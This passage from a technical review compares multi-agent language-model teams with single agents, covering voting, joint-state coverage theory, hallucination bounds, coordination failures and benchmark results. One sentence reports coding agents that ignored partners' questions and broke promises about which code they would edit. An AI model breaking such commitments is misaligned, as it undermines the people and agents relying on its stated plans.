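The market report on electric bicycles has few steps like this. Agents could vote on which sales figure to copy from a given table. But two good paragraphs about safety regulations will never match word for word, so another model would have to decide whether they agree, and it could be wrong too. There is also no list of steps for deciding which competitors matter. If most agents choose a bad plan, voting on the later steps will help them carry it out more reliably but won't correct it.

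Even in the puzzle, errors were not fully independent. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason. The method requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, and an average accuracy of 99.9% does not guarantee that. If a position led most agents to the same wrong move, more votes would make that move more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to break such patterns. They have also begun to let agents propose and vote on how to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where it is still easy to tell whether two answers are the same.

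## Theory: situations that training data and joint states do not cover

The formula *p*ⁿ gives every step in a chain the same chance of success. In practice, an agent's error rate depends on its situation, and learned systems usually do worse in situations unlike those in their training data. A team can get into many more situations than a single agent, so it has more ways to end up in an unfamiliar one.

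### How the number of joint states grows

Suppose each agent can be in one of 20 local states, such as waiting for a document, holding two sources that disagree, or retrying a failed search. Two agents then have 20 × 20 = 400 joint states, and five agents have

20⁵ = 3,200,000

A sixth agent raises the number of joint states to 64 million. If a developer recorded 100 moments in each of 10,000 runs of the five-agent team, the records would cover less than a third of that team's joint states, even if no state repeated.

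A language-model agent has far more than twenty local states, because its local state includes all the text in its context. But many joint states never occur. MetaGPT's engineer waits for a design before it writes code, so it is never coding while the product manager is still drafting the first requirements. AutoGen's group chat lets agents speak in almost any order, so it rules out fewer combinations.

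### Acting on a partial view

The standard mathematical model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to language models and write it as

⟨*I*, *S*, {*O*ᵢ}, {*A*ᵢ}, *R*, *T*, *H*⟩

*I* is the set of agents and *S* is the set of full states. *O*ᵢ contains agent *i*'s possible observations, which are its prompts, and *A*ᵢ contains its possible replies. *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and all the agents' replies. *R* is a reward for the whole team, and *H* is the maximum number of turns. Each agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing its reply based on its own history of prompts and replies. The goal is to find the policies that together maximize the expected total reward.

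The reward depends on every agent's replies, but each policy receives only one agent's history. In the report on electric bicycles, the sales agent should count the same countries as the competitor agent. If the competitor agent counts only the European Union half the time and all of Europe the other half, and no message indicates which, the sales agent will choose wrongly in half of all cases. A better base model would not help, because the sales agent's context is the same in both situations.

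Bernstein, Givan, Immerman and Zilberstein proved in 2002 that no efficient algorithm can find the best policies for every problem of this kind, even with only two agents. This result applies to the worst case, and many practical problems are easier.

### What learning from fixed data requires

Suppose a developer wants to learn a policy from records of earlier runs, without trying it out. The records are useful only if they contain the situations the new policy will lead to. Let *d*(*s*) be how often the new policy visits state *s*, and μ(*s*) how often the data contain it. The coverage ratio is

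*C* = max over *s* of *d*(*s*)/μ(*s*)

Full versions of the condition use pairs of states and actions. In standard guarantees, the number of records needed is roughly proportional to *C*. If the policy visits a state that is not in the data, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

For example, suppose an agent is dealing with a failed search in 10% of the recorded moments but in 30% of moments under the new policy, a ratio of 3. If five such agents fail independently, all five are in this state in 0.1⁵ of the recorded moments (1 in 100,000) and 0.3⁵ of moments under the new policy (243 in 100,000), a ratio of 3⁵ = 243.

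The figure of 243 assumes that the searches fail independently. If they always fail together, both in the data and in use, the ratio stays at 3. If they fail independently in the data, but in use a single outage stops all five at once 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.3/0.00001 = 30,000. A developer who tests each agent separately faces much the same problem, because the tests contain no shared failures.

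### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

A policy's own mistakes can also take it outside its training data. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) for programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in the kind of state the expert visits. One mistake may take it to a state the expert never reached. The expert's demonstrations don't show what to do there, so in the worst case the learner gets every remaining step wrong.

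A first mistake at step *t* of *T* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 wrong steps, and the expected number of wrong steps is at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2

This limit grows with the square of the task's length, as does Ross and Bagnell's own bound, *T*²ε. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the limit is about five wrong steps, compared with 0.1 if the learner could recover immediately from every mistake. Ross and Bagnell propose letting the learner act and having the expert show the right action in the states the learner reaches.

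In a team, one agent's mistake can put another agent in an unfamiliar state. If the sales agent sends a table with two columns swapped, the writing agent has to work from an input unlike any of its examples.

### How far this applies to prompted teams

AutoGen and MetaGPT use developer-written prompts with a base model instead of learning a policy over joint states. The base model learned mostly from other text, in which hardly any of the team's exact joint states appear, so the coverage ratio is infinite and the theory guarantees nothing about these systems. They still complete many tasks, which shows that a team can succeed without having seen its exact situation. GPTSwarm is closer to the theory because it learns from runs of the team, but its developers tuned it on the same crosswords they used to test it.

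For a team of prompted agents, an "unfamiliar situation" could involve a fact that was rare in the training data, a kind of conversation between models that was rare in it, or a combination of agents' states that the designer never tested. These problems have different causes and remedies.

### Facts that were rare in training

Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. Learning a thousand birthdays does not help a model predict the next person's, so it has to guess any birthday it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues use such facts to explain why models hallucinate even when their training data has no errors.

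They start by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement, and classifying a given statement as valid or not. A language model gives every statement a probability, so it can also serve as a classifier that accepts any statement above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's statements that are false. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and false statements it could plausibly make, and δ measures how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies at the threshold. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small. For each person's birthday, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small too. A model that cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones must therefore often state a wrong one.

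We can estimate how often this will happen by counting the facts that appear only once in the training data. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people who appear only once. Then about a fifth of the birthday mentions in new text of the same kind will be of people who are not in the training data. A model that imitates this text will also state birthdays it was not trained on about a fifth of the time, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

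The exact theorem subtracts some small terms, so with 100 million training examples, a once-only share of 20% and accurate probabilities, the minimum error rate is about 18%. *Innovation* (2026) describes the same relationship in terms of "missing mass", the total probability of facts missing from the training data.

These results concern base models, which have not yet been trained to answer questions. A model can avoid the errors by replying "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala add in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about arithmetic or about facts that appear more than once in the training data. Invented references to well-known books therefore need another explanation.

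To stop tests from rewarding guesses, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model with 80% confidence would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average if it answered, so it does better by answering "I don't know".

A multi-agent team has the same gaps in its knowledge as a single agent with the same base model, and both can often fill them by searching. But the team's design affects how easily a guess can be detected. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one researcher's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Agents that answer such a question independently will often disagree, which suggests that they are guessing. If one agent answers first and passes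 its date on, the others may repeat it, and the disagreement never appears. Comparing independent answers also doesn't reveal a misconception that many models share.

### Conversations between models

Base models learn mainly from text that people wrote, and developers have usually trained them further to assist a person. Messages from other models are a different kind of input. Kalai and colleagues' theorem about answers to prompts assumes that the training data contain model dialogues with the same mix of prompts that the model receives in use. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect even higher error rates where it fails, but don't estimate how much higher.

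In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested how well models work together without a fixed message format. Two agents had to find a way through a 6 × 6 maze. Each received a map with about half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move, but they could describe the maze however they liked. The researchers tested 32 models, each paired with a copy of itself. Each model also solved mazes alone, first with a complete map and then with both partial maps.

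The most useful comparison gives a single agent both partial maps, so that it has exactly the information the pair has between them. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps than with a complete one. But nearly all did worse in a pair than alone, including some that solved almost every maze by themselves. Davidson and colleagues found that the limits on turns and context were unlikely to explain the drop.

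In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave coordinates with the row first and the other read them with the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mistake. They shared all their training but still misunderstood each other because neither had stated which order it was using.

Davidson and colleagues also paired different models. They scored each attempt by the fraction of the distance to the goal that the agents covered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 wrote the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. When o3 began, it defined the coordinates, gave the starting position and asked for the missing cells. In a conversation GPT-4.1 mini started, o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style.

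Models had somewhat more difficulty with unfamiliar partners. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of itself than with the other, and the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models. Pairs of weak models improved substantially when o3 wrote only a clear first message and a weak model then took over. Bringing o3 in after several turns helped less. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may establish conventions more reliably.

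A message can also be clear but leave out how sure the sender is. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, show how this can stop information from getting through. In their model, two agents have to decide between yes and no. The probability that yes is right is

0.5 + 0.20*a* + 0.15*ab* + 0.10*abc*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 or −1. The first agent knows *a* and *c*, and the second knows *b*. Suppose *a* = 1, *b* = −1 and *c* = 1. The probability of yes is then 0.45, so the agents should choose no.

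If they exchange only their preferred answers, the first agent sends yes, because the probability is 0.70 given what it knows. The second agent works out that *a* = 1, calculates 0.55 and also sends yes. It would also have sent yes if *b* had been 1, so the first agent learns nothing about *b* and keeps its answer. If they exchange probabilities instead, the second agent sends 0.55, where it would have sent 0.85 for *b* = 1. The first agent can then work out *b*, calculate 0.45 and choose the right answer. Agents that exchange only answers make the wrong choice in a quarter of all cases in this model.

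The advantage depends on accurate probabilities. Shi and colleagues gave language-model agents the same kind of maze task and found that asking them to state probabilities often worked no better than asking for their preferred move. Correcting the probabilities, so that moves rated at 70% were right about 70% of the time, consistently improved the results.

### Combinations that nobody tested

Agents can also fail together even when each does its job reasonably well. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a retailer with three agents. The first forecasts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles. The second orders a huge stock based on the current price, while the third raises the price by 250% to profit from the surge. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. Separate tests of the ordering and pricing agents could find nothing wrong, because the problem exists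 only in their joint state.

A developer can't test all 3.2 million joint states of the team, but can test every joint state of each pair of agents. Five agents form ten pairs with 400 joint states each, or 4,000 in all. Each test of the whole team covers one joint state per pair, so 400 well-chosen tests can cover all 4,000. These tests would expose the clash between the order and the price, but they could miss a failure that occurs only when three agents are in particular states.

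This works only if the developer knows in advance which agents there will be. In the systems that *SwarmBench* (2026) studies, an orchestrator creates agents during the run and chooses a role, base model, tools and instructions for each. The developer can test the orchestrator on many tasks but cannot list the teams it will create.

### Whether a shared description is enough

One reply to the coverage argument is that language models respond to descriptions, and very different states can have the same description. Suppose an orchestrator should send a report back whenever a figure lacks a source. For this decision, the 3.2 million joint states fall into two groups, and a model that has learned the rule can apply it to a state it has never seen. The data therefore need to cover the features that determine the right action, and there may be far fewer of these than states.

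This fails when the same description covers situations that differ in important ways. In another of Reid and colleagues' hypothetical examples, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the problem is over and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand then overloads the substation.

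Some of the evidence supports the reply. ADIAS tuned an agent on one type of household task, and the agent also did well on other types, although they all took place in similar rooms. The maze results are more mixed. Most models did badly in pairs on a task they could solve alone, but one clear opening message recovered much of the loss for weak models, so these models could cooperate once someone had described the situation properly.

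*DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger test, which spread a very large collection of artificial tools across a network of agents. Each agent saw only its own tools and its immediate neighbours, and only the agent that received the task saw the full instructions. The tools' outputs depended on secret keys, so a model could not guess the answer and had to find the tools through other agents.

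| Method, all with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 5.2% |
| Prompt that tells agents to seek and offer help | 7.8% |
| First agent knows the route to every tool | 33.6% |
| Every request goes to all neighbours | 40.6% |
| Neighbours exchange routing information beforehand | 33.8% |
| The same, and agents also learn from experience | 53.7% |

Telling agents where the tools were helped a lot, while general instructions to cooperate hardly helped. The agents exchanged this information while practising on separate tasks, so they had not already seen the test tasks. Cheng and colleagues used artificial tasks that tested little besides finding tools, and the results may not carry over to work with ambiguous requests. Still, these results and the maze results suggest that current models can often handle a new combination once they have a good description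 of it, but are much worse at detecting what the description lacks.

### Training agents together

Developers can also give models direct experience of working in a team. Most attempts use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Park, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced MAPoRL, in which several models answer a question independently and then discuss it over several turns. A verifier scores the answers and the discussion, and models get extra reward for correcting mistakes and persuading others of the right answer. All the models train together on these scores.

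Park and colleagues report that the benefits of joint training carried over to subject areas outside the training data. When they trained models to imitate transcripts of good team discussions, accuracy fell. Ross and Bagnell's analysis may explain this drop, since transcripts of successful discussions contain few examples of recovering from a bad one.

Liu and colleagues, who described language-model teams as Dec-POMDPs, developed a method called MAGRPO. The team attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each attempt's score with the average of the group:

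advantage = *R* − average *R*

where *R* is the total reward for the attempt from that point on. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, and the training makes the agents' replies in the first two attempts more likely and those in the other two less likely. Every agent gets the same credit, even if only one of them caused the failure.

The main test used two coding models with three billion parameters each, one to write a helper function and the other to write the main function. The models were rewarded for writing valid code, passing tests and using the helper properly in the main function. Liu and colleagues compared the pair with a single seven-billion-parameter model on HumanEval and on CoopHumanEval, a set of problems they selected or wrote because two agents could divide them sensibly.

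| System | HumanEval, tests passed | CoopHumanEval, tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| One 7B model, trained on the task | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two 3B models, untrained, working in parallel | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two 3B models, untrained, one after the other | 56.4% | 55.2% |
| Two 3B models, trained together, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B models, trained together, several turns with error reports | 68.4% | 75.0% |

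Training clearly taught the pair to work together. When the agents exchanged no messages, training added 19 points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval. The main agent sometimes learned to add backup code in case the helper's function failed. The evidence that a trained pair beats a trained single agent is weaker. In the last row, the pair received reports of errors in its code, but the single model did not. Without these reports, the pair scored four points lower than the trained single model on HumanEval and 4.5 points higher on CoopHumanEval, whose problems were chosen to suit a pair.

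Liu and colleagues also trained two agents to write summaries, and the pair scored 94.5%, against 36.7% for a single model. But the score was based on features such as the relative length of the two summaries and the number of transition words, so it is weak evidence of their quality.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has used joint training on a much larger scale. Its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), introduces Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator divides a task among agents that work in parallel. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning and kept the other agents' models fixed, so the orchestrator did not have to adapt to partners that were also changing. K2.5 can use up to 100 agents and 1,500 steps, and its successor, K2.6, can use up to 300 agents and 4,000 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*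 (2026) found no other industrial system whose developer had publicly described training the orchestrator this way.

Moonshot measures progress in critical steps, which count only the longest branch when agents work in parallel. If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and three agents take 8, 10 and 12, the team has taken 32 steps but only 14 critical steps. This measure discourages the orchestrator from creating agents that don't shorten the work. According to Kimi's announcement, the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent on broad searches, and it cut running time by 80% in the company's internal tests.

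The gain in accuracy was smaller. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, a single agent scored 60.6% and the swarm scored 78.4%, according to the model card for *Kimi K2.5*. But a single agent with software to manage its context reached 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require a team. On WideSearch, which involves collecting many pieces of information, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. These results do not show how much the joint training contributed, because none of them compares the trained orchestrator with an untrained one.

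Teams also complicate training. Methods like MAGRPO build on GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that after agents exchange a few messages, different attempts at the same task have led to different prompts. A reply may then score above average only because the earlier conversation went better. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) considers whether all the agents should share one trained model or each role should have its own. Separate models can specialise, but each learns from less data than a shared model, which learns from every role's experience.

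Cheng and colleagues tried three kinds of training on DecArena's networks, and none worked well. Agents trained to imitate successful runs solved 0.8% of the tasks, and after further training with GRPO they solved 0.5%. In the third method, a version of the model that had access to the routes was used to train one that did not. This reached 5.7%, about the same as the larger Qwen model with an ordinary prompt. The trained models had only four billion parameters, which may partly explain these results.

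## Controlled comparisons of teams with single agents

In most of their own tests, the developers gave the team tools, error messages or extra attempts that the single agent lacked. The largest controlled comparison so far is *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), by Kim and colleagues. The preprint of December 2025 covered 180 combinations of benchmark, base model and layout. The revision of April 2026 covers 260, and Nature Machine Intelligence has since published the study.

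### Six benchmarks and five layouts

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had three working agents, and every layout had the same tools and task instructions. The table gives success rates averaged across the models. The brackets show the percentage change from the single agent's rate, so the 80.8% gain on finance is a rise of 28 percentage points.

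| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | independent (−35%) |
| WorkBench (office tasks such as email and calendars) | 62.9% | decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
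| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52.2% | hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

Averaged over all benchmarks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. This average depends heavily on finance, the only benchmark with large gains. Without it, the teams would have done about 15% worse.

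The independent team came last on five benchmarks, but its aggregator only joined the agents' answers together, so this result is not evidence against voting. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for any one model and layout. The results on these two benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence than those on the other four.

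It is less clear that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the maximum number of steps and that every layout used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they also report that a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. They calculate coordination overhead from these turns:

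overhead = (*T*_team − *T*_single) / *T*_single

The increase over a single agent is (11.4 − 7.2)/7.2 = 58% for the independent team and 515% for the hybrid team. The paper also describes these figures as 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens of a single agent. Single agents solved about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens as centralised teams, with nearly the same success rate.

According to the appendix, a single agent could take at most ten steps, while a centralised team could have five rounds in which three agents each took three steps, or 45 steps in all. The teams therefore probably used more computation, which makes their losses to single agents more convincing. Their gain on finance is less convincing, since a single agent with more steps might have caught up.

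### Why finance divides well and crafting does not

Kim and colleagues print simplified traces from the two extremes. In PlanCraft, an agent must craft an item from the materials in its inventory. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall.

A centralised team split the crafting task among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, and the third did the crafting. But looking up a recipe takes a single step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary. The other two added messages for the orchestrator to read and used part of the budget.

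The finance example involves a merger. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and spent turns three to seven following one lead after another without looking broadly enough. In the centralised team, one agent covered regulation and news, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the companies' operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The three agents could start without each other's results, and each could study its own documents in more depth. In crafting, each action changes the situation for the next, so agents can do little in parallel.

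Kim and colleagues argue that this dependence between steps matters more than difficulty. They gave the two benchmarks almost identical complexity scores, 0.407 for finance and 0.419 for PlanCraft, yet teams did well on finance and badly on PlanCraft. However, they based these scores partly on how badly teams had done on each benchmark, so the scores don't measure difficulty independently. The traces are better evidence, although there are only two.

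In Kim and colleagues' analysis, inefficient layouts also lost more on tasks with many tools, such as WorkBench with its 16. This pattern is uncertain, because it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. It also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to split a large set of tools among several agents.

### What "17 times the errors" means

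The study's best-known result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times. Kim and colleagues use "error amplification" for two different measures, so this number is easy to misread.

The task-level factor is a ratio of failure rates. If *P* is the share of tasks solved,

*A*_task = (1 − *P*_team) / (1 − *P*_single)

On finance, centralised teams failed a little over half as often as the single agent (0.369/0.651 = 0.57). On PlanCraft, independent teams failed almost twice as often as the single agent (0.830/0.432 = 1.92). The average success rates that Kim and colleagues list for each layout give a ratio of team to single-agent failure rates of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones.

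The trace-level factor is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the traces. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. The paper gives no formula. A Google Research post by Kim and Liu describes the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. It cannot mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents already failed on more than half of the tasks.

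It is also unclear what the figure captures in an independent team, whose agents exchange no messages. When Kim and colleagues sorted errors into types, they counted no coordination failures in these teams. Factual errors, which they measured separately, rose by 4.6% in independent teams and fell by an average of 22.7% in teams with an orchestrator or a debate. Centralised teams were especially good at avoiding omissions, such as ignoring a number that had come up earlier. Omissions affected 8.3% of their work, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. So there is fairly good evidence that checking reduces errors, but the reduction is much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

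Kim and colleagues then used regression to test which measurements predict success. Error amplification was not a significant predictor by itself (*p* = 0.658, where *p* is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no effect), but only in combination with the single agent's score. Layouts with high amplification did worse on tasks where single agents did well, and this result remained significant after correction for the similarity of results within a benchmark (*p* = 0.030).

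Kim and colleagues used a single value of each coordination measure for each layout across all benchmarks. With five layouts, there are only five values of error amplification, so the analysis can hardly separate its effect from other differences between the layouts. The coordination measures also add little to the predictions. A model that used only the base model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it, compared with 37.3% for the full model, which had 20 parameters.

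### How far equal budgets change the result

A team that debates should be compared with a single agent that gets the same amount of computation, and this is usually more than people expect. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and from the second round each agent reads the latest answers of all the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many independent answers the same tokens would buy:

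*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *r* is the fraction of a single attempt's tokens that are in the answer rather than the prompt. Five agents debating for three rounds make 15 calls, and the second term adds up to 40*r* for reading the other agents' answers. In an experiment with Llama 3.1-8B, this debate used as many tokens as 22 independent answers.

The debate answered 56.7% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with only 13,982 tokens, though the difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error. After debating, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% when five agents answered separately. A developer who treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would therefore be wrong more often with the debate.

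Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reanalysed nine published studies, including those by Kim, Choi and Jwalapuram and their colleagues. In 123 comparisons that included a result for a vote, a team beat a single answer from the same model, but in 53 of these it did not beat the vote. Across all the studies, teams averaged 5.1 percentage points below votes and 1.2 points below single agents matched on a resource such as steps or reasoning tokens. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of teams, so these averages do not describe the whole field. Teams did better on average in only one study, by two points, and that study contributed just two comparisons.

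The narrow gap at matched resources comes largely from one study, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026). Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers, and tested them on questions that required combining several facts. They report that single agents consistently matched or beat the teams. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi analyzed 96 of their comparisons and found that the teams scored 0.7 points lower on average. However, one of these "teams" was a single agent that refined its answer in one continuous context. Without it, the teams scored 0.2 points higher on average, so the average result is closer to a tie than the title suggests.

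Tran and Kiela base their theoretical argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing a text cannot increase the information it contains about a question. A single agent that made perfect use of a set of documents would therefore do at least as well as a team whose members pass on summaries of them.

Real models do not use long contexts perfectly, so a team could do better than a single agent. In Kim and colleagues' finance tasks, the agents also searched for new material, so the theorem does not rule out a gain there. Three agents can find documents that one agent with limited steps would miss.

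A team that finds more documents than a single agent may win because it has better information, not because it coordinates better. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites work by Ao and colleagues, who show that a comparison cannot separate the effects of information and coordination if both change at once. It also cites Xu and colleagues (2026), who found that a single agent with the same tools and retrieved documents often matched or beat multi-agent workflows at much lower cost.

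Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from a prediction market. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for every method, kept the information the same and turned web search off, but let the amount of computation vary. Two of the five methods gave the best accuracy for their cost, but no difference between any two methods remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Any effect of the coordination method was too small to detect with 100 questions.

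### Split information and shared code

In theory, communication helps most when each agent knows something the others do not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task in which five agents choose among four candidates. All five agents see four facts that favour the wrong candidate, but each sees only two of the six facts that favour the right one.

| Method, all with Llama 3.1-8B | Right choice |
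|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | 92.5% |
| Random guess | 25% |
| Debate with messages taken from unrelated questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote of five agents without discussion | 7.7% |

Debate beat a vote, as the theory predicts, because the agents had facts to exchange. But the agents shared all their private facts on only 6% of questions, and they did worse than random guessing. They did better even with messages about unrelated questions than with the real ones, perhaps because the real messages mostly repeated the case for the wrong candidate. A single agent with all the facts solved nearly every problem and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. The model was a small one from 2024, and stronger models may share information better. Still, a developer who can put all the evidence in one context should try that first.

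*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic division of work, in which two agents add different features to the same software. It has 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, knew only its own feature and could message its partner at any time. The benchmark then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. The features were compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions changed overlapping code.

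Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, around half the success rate of a single agent writing both features. Across the five models tested, the average drop was 30%. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, because agents solved most easy tasks even in pairs and few hard tasks even alone.

The budget is an unlikely explanation, because Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit of 100 actions per agent. Messages reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes but did not raise the success rate. Two pieces of code can merge cleanly and still not work together, for example because each agent assumed the other had left a function unchanged. Some agents ignored direct questions or sent warnings too late, and others broke promises about which lines they would edit.

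The team's design probably contributed to the result, since it had no orchestrator to divide the work and neither agent could see the other's files. Kim and colleagues' hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator, came within about one percentage point of a single agent on SWE-bench Verified. But their agents worked together on one repair rather than on two features that might conflict, so the orchestrator is not the only difference. A useful further test would give pairs of agents a shared copy of the code.

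### Whether stronger models gain less

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that teams help weak agents and hurt strong ones, and that the effect reverses when an agent working alone succeeds on about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, GPT-5 nano solved 1 of 20 tasks alone and 7 in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 15 alone and 14 in the same kind of team.

The threshold comes from two terms in the regression. Kim and colleagues express each variable in standard deviations from its average, and the effect of adding agents is then proportional to

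0.040 − 0.236 × *P*_single

This reaches zero when *P*_single is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, or a success rate of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below average to 0.7 above.

The second term is also uncertain. Its *p*-value is 0.004 in the basic analysis but 0.105 after correcting for the similarity of results within a benchmark. In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues cite a corrected *p*-value of 0.004 in support of the threshold, but that value belongs to a different term, which shows only that teams also do better on tasks where single agents do well.

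They also checked the rule on eight models and two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases. However, they compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams had scored highest. With only 20 tasks, the best of four scores will often be high by luck, which makes gains look more common. In five of the 15 correct predictions, the team and the single agent differed by one task.

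Chance can also produce a threshold where none exists. Suppose a single agent and a team both have a true success rate of 45% on two sets of tasks. By luck, the agent scores 55% on the first set and 35% on the second, while the team scores 45% on both. The team then appears to lose ten points where the agent is strong and gain ten where it is weak. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, prove that comparing a gain with the baseline used to calculate it always biases the result in this direction. They avoided this by measuring each model's ability on different types of task from the one used to calculate the gain.

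Results with newer models give the rule some support. Kim and colleagues ran three more models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. The gains were much larger for the two Gemini models, which scored below the threshold alone. However, the equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three models, but it was best for none. The equation's 87% success rate at choosing the best layout applies to new combinations from the benchmarks it was fitted on. The journal version therefore calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

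### The threshold in customer service

Yang and Shi tested the rule on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company while following a written policy. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that looked up and changed records, and an advisor that interpreted the policy. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations.

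Yang and Shi measured how many tokens the single agent wrote in each conversation and let the team write up to four times the 75th percentile. The table shows four of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed their technical checks.

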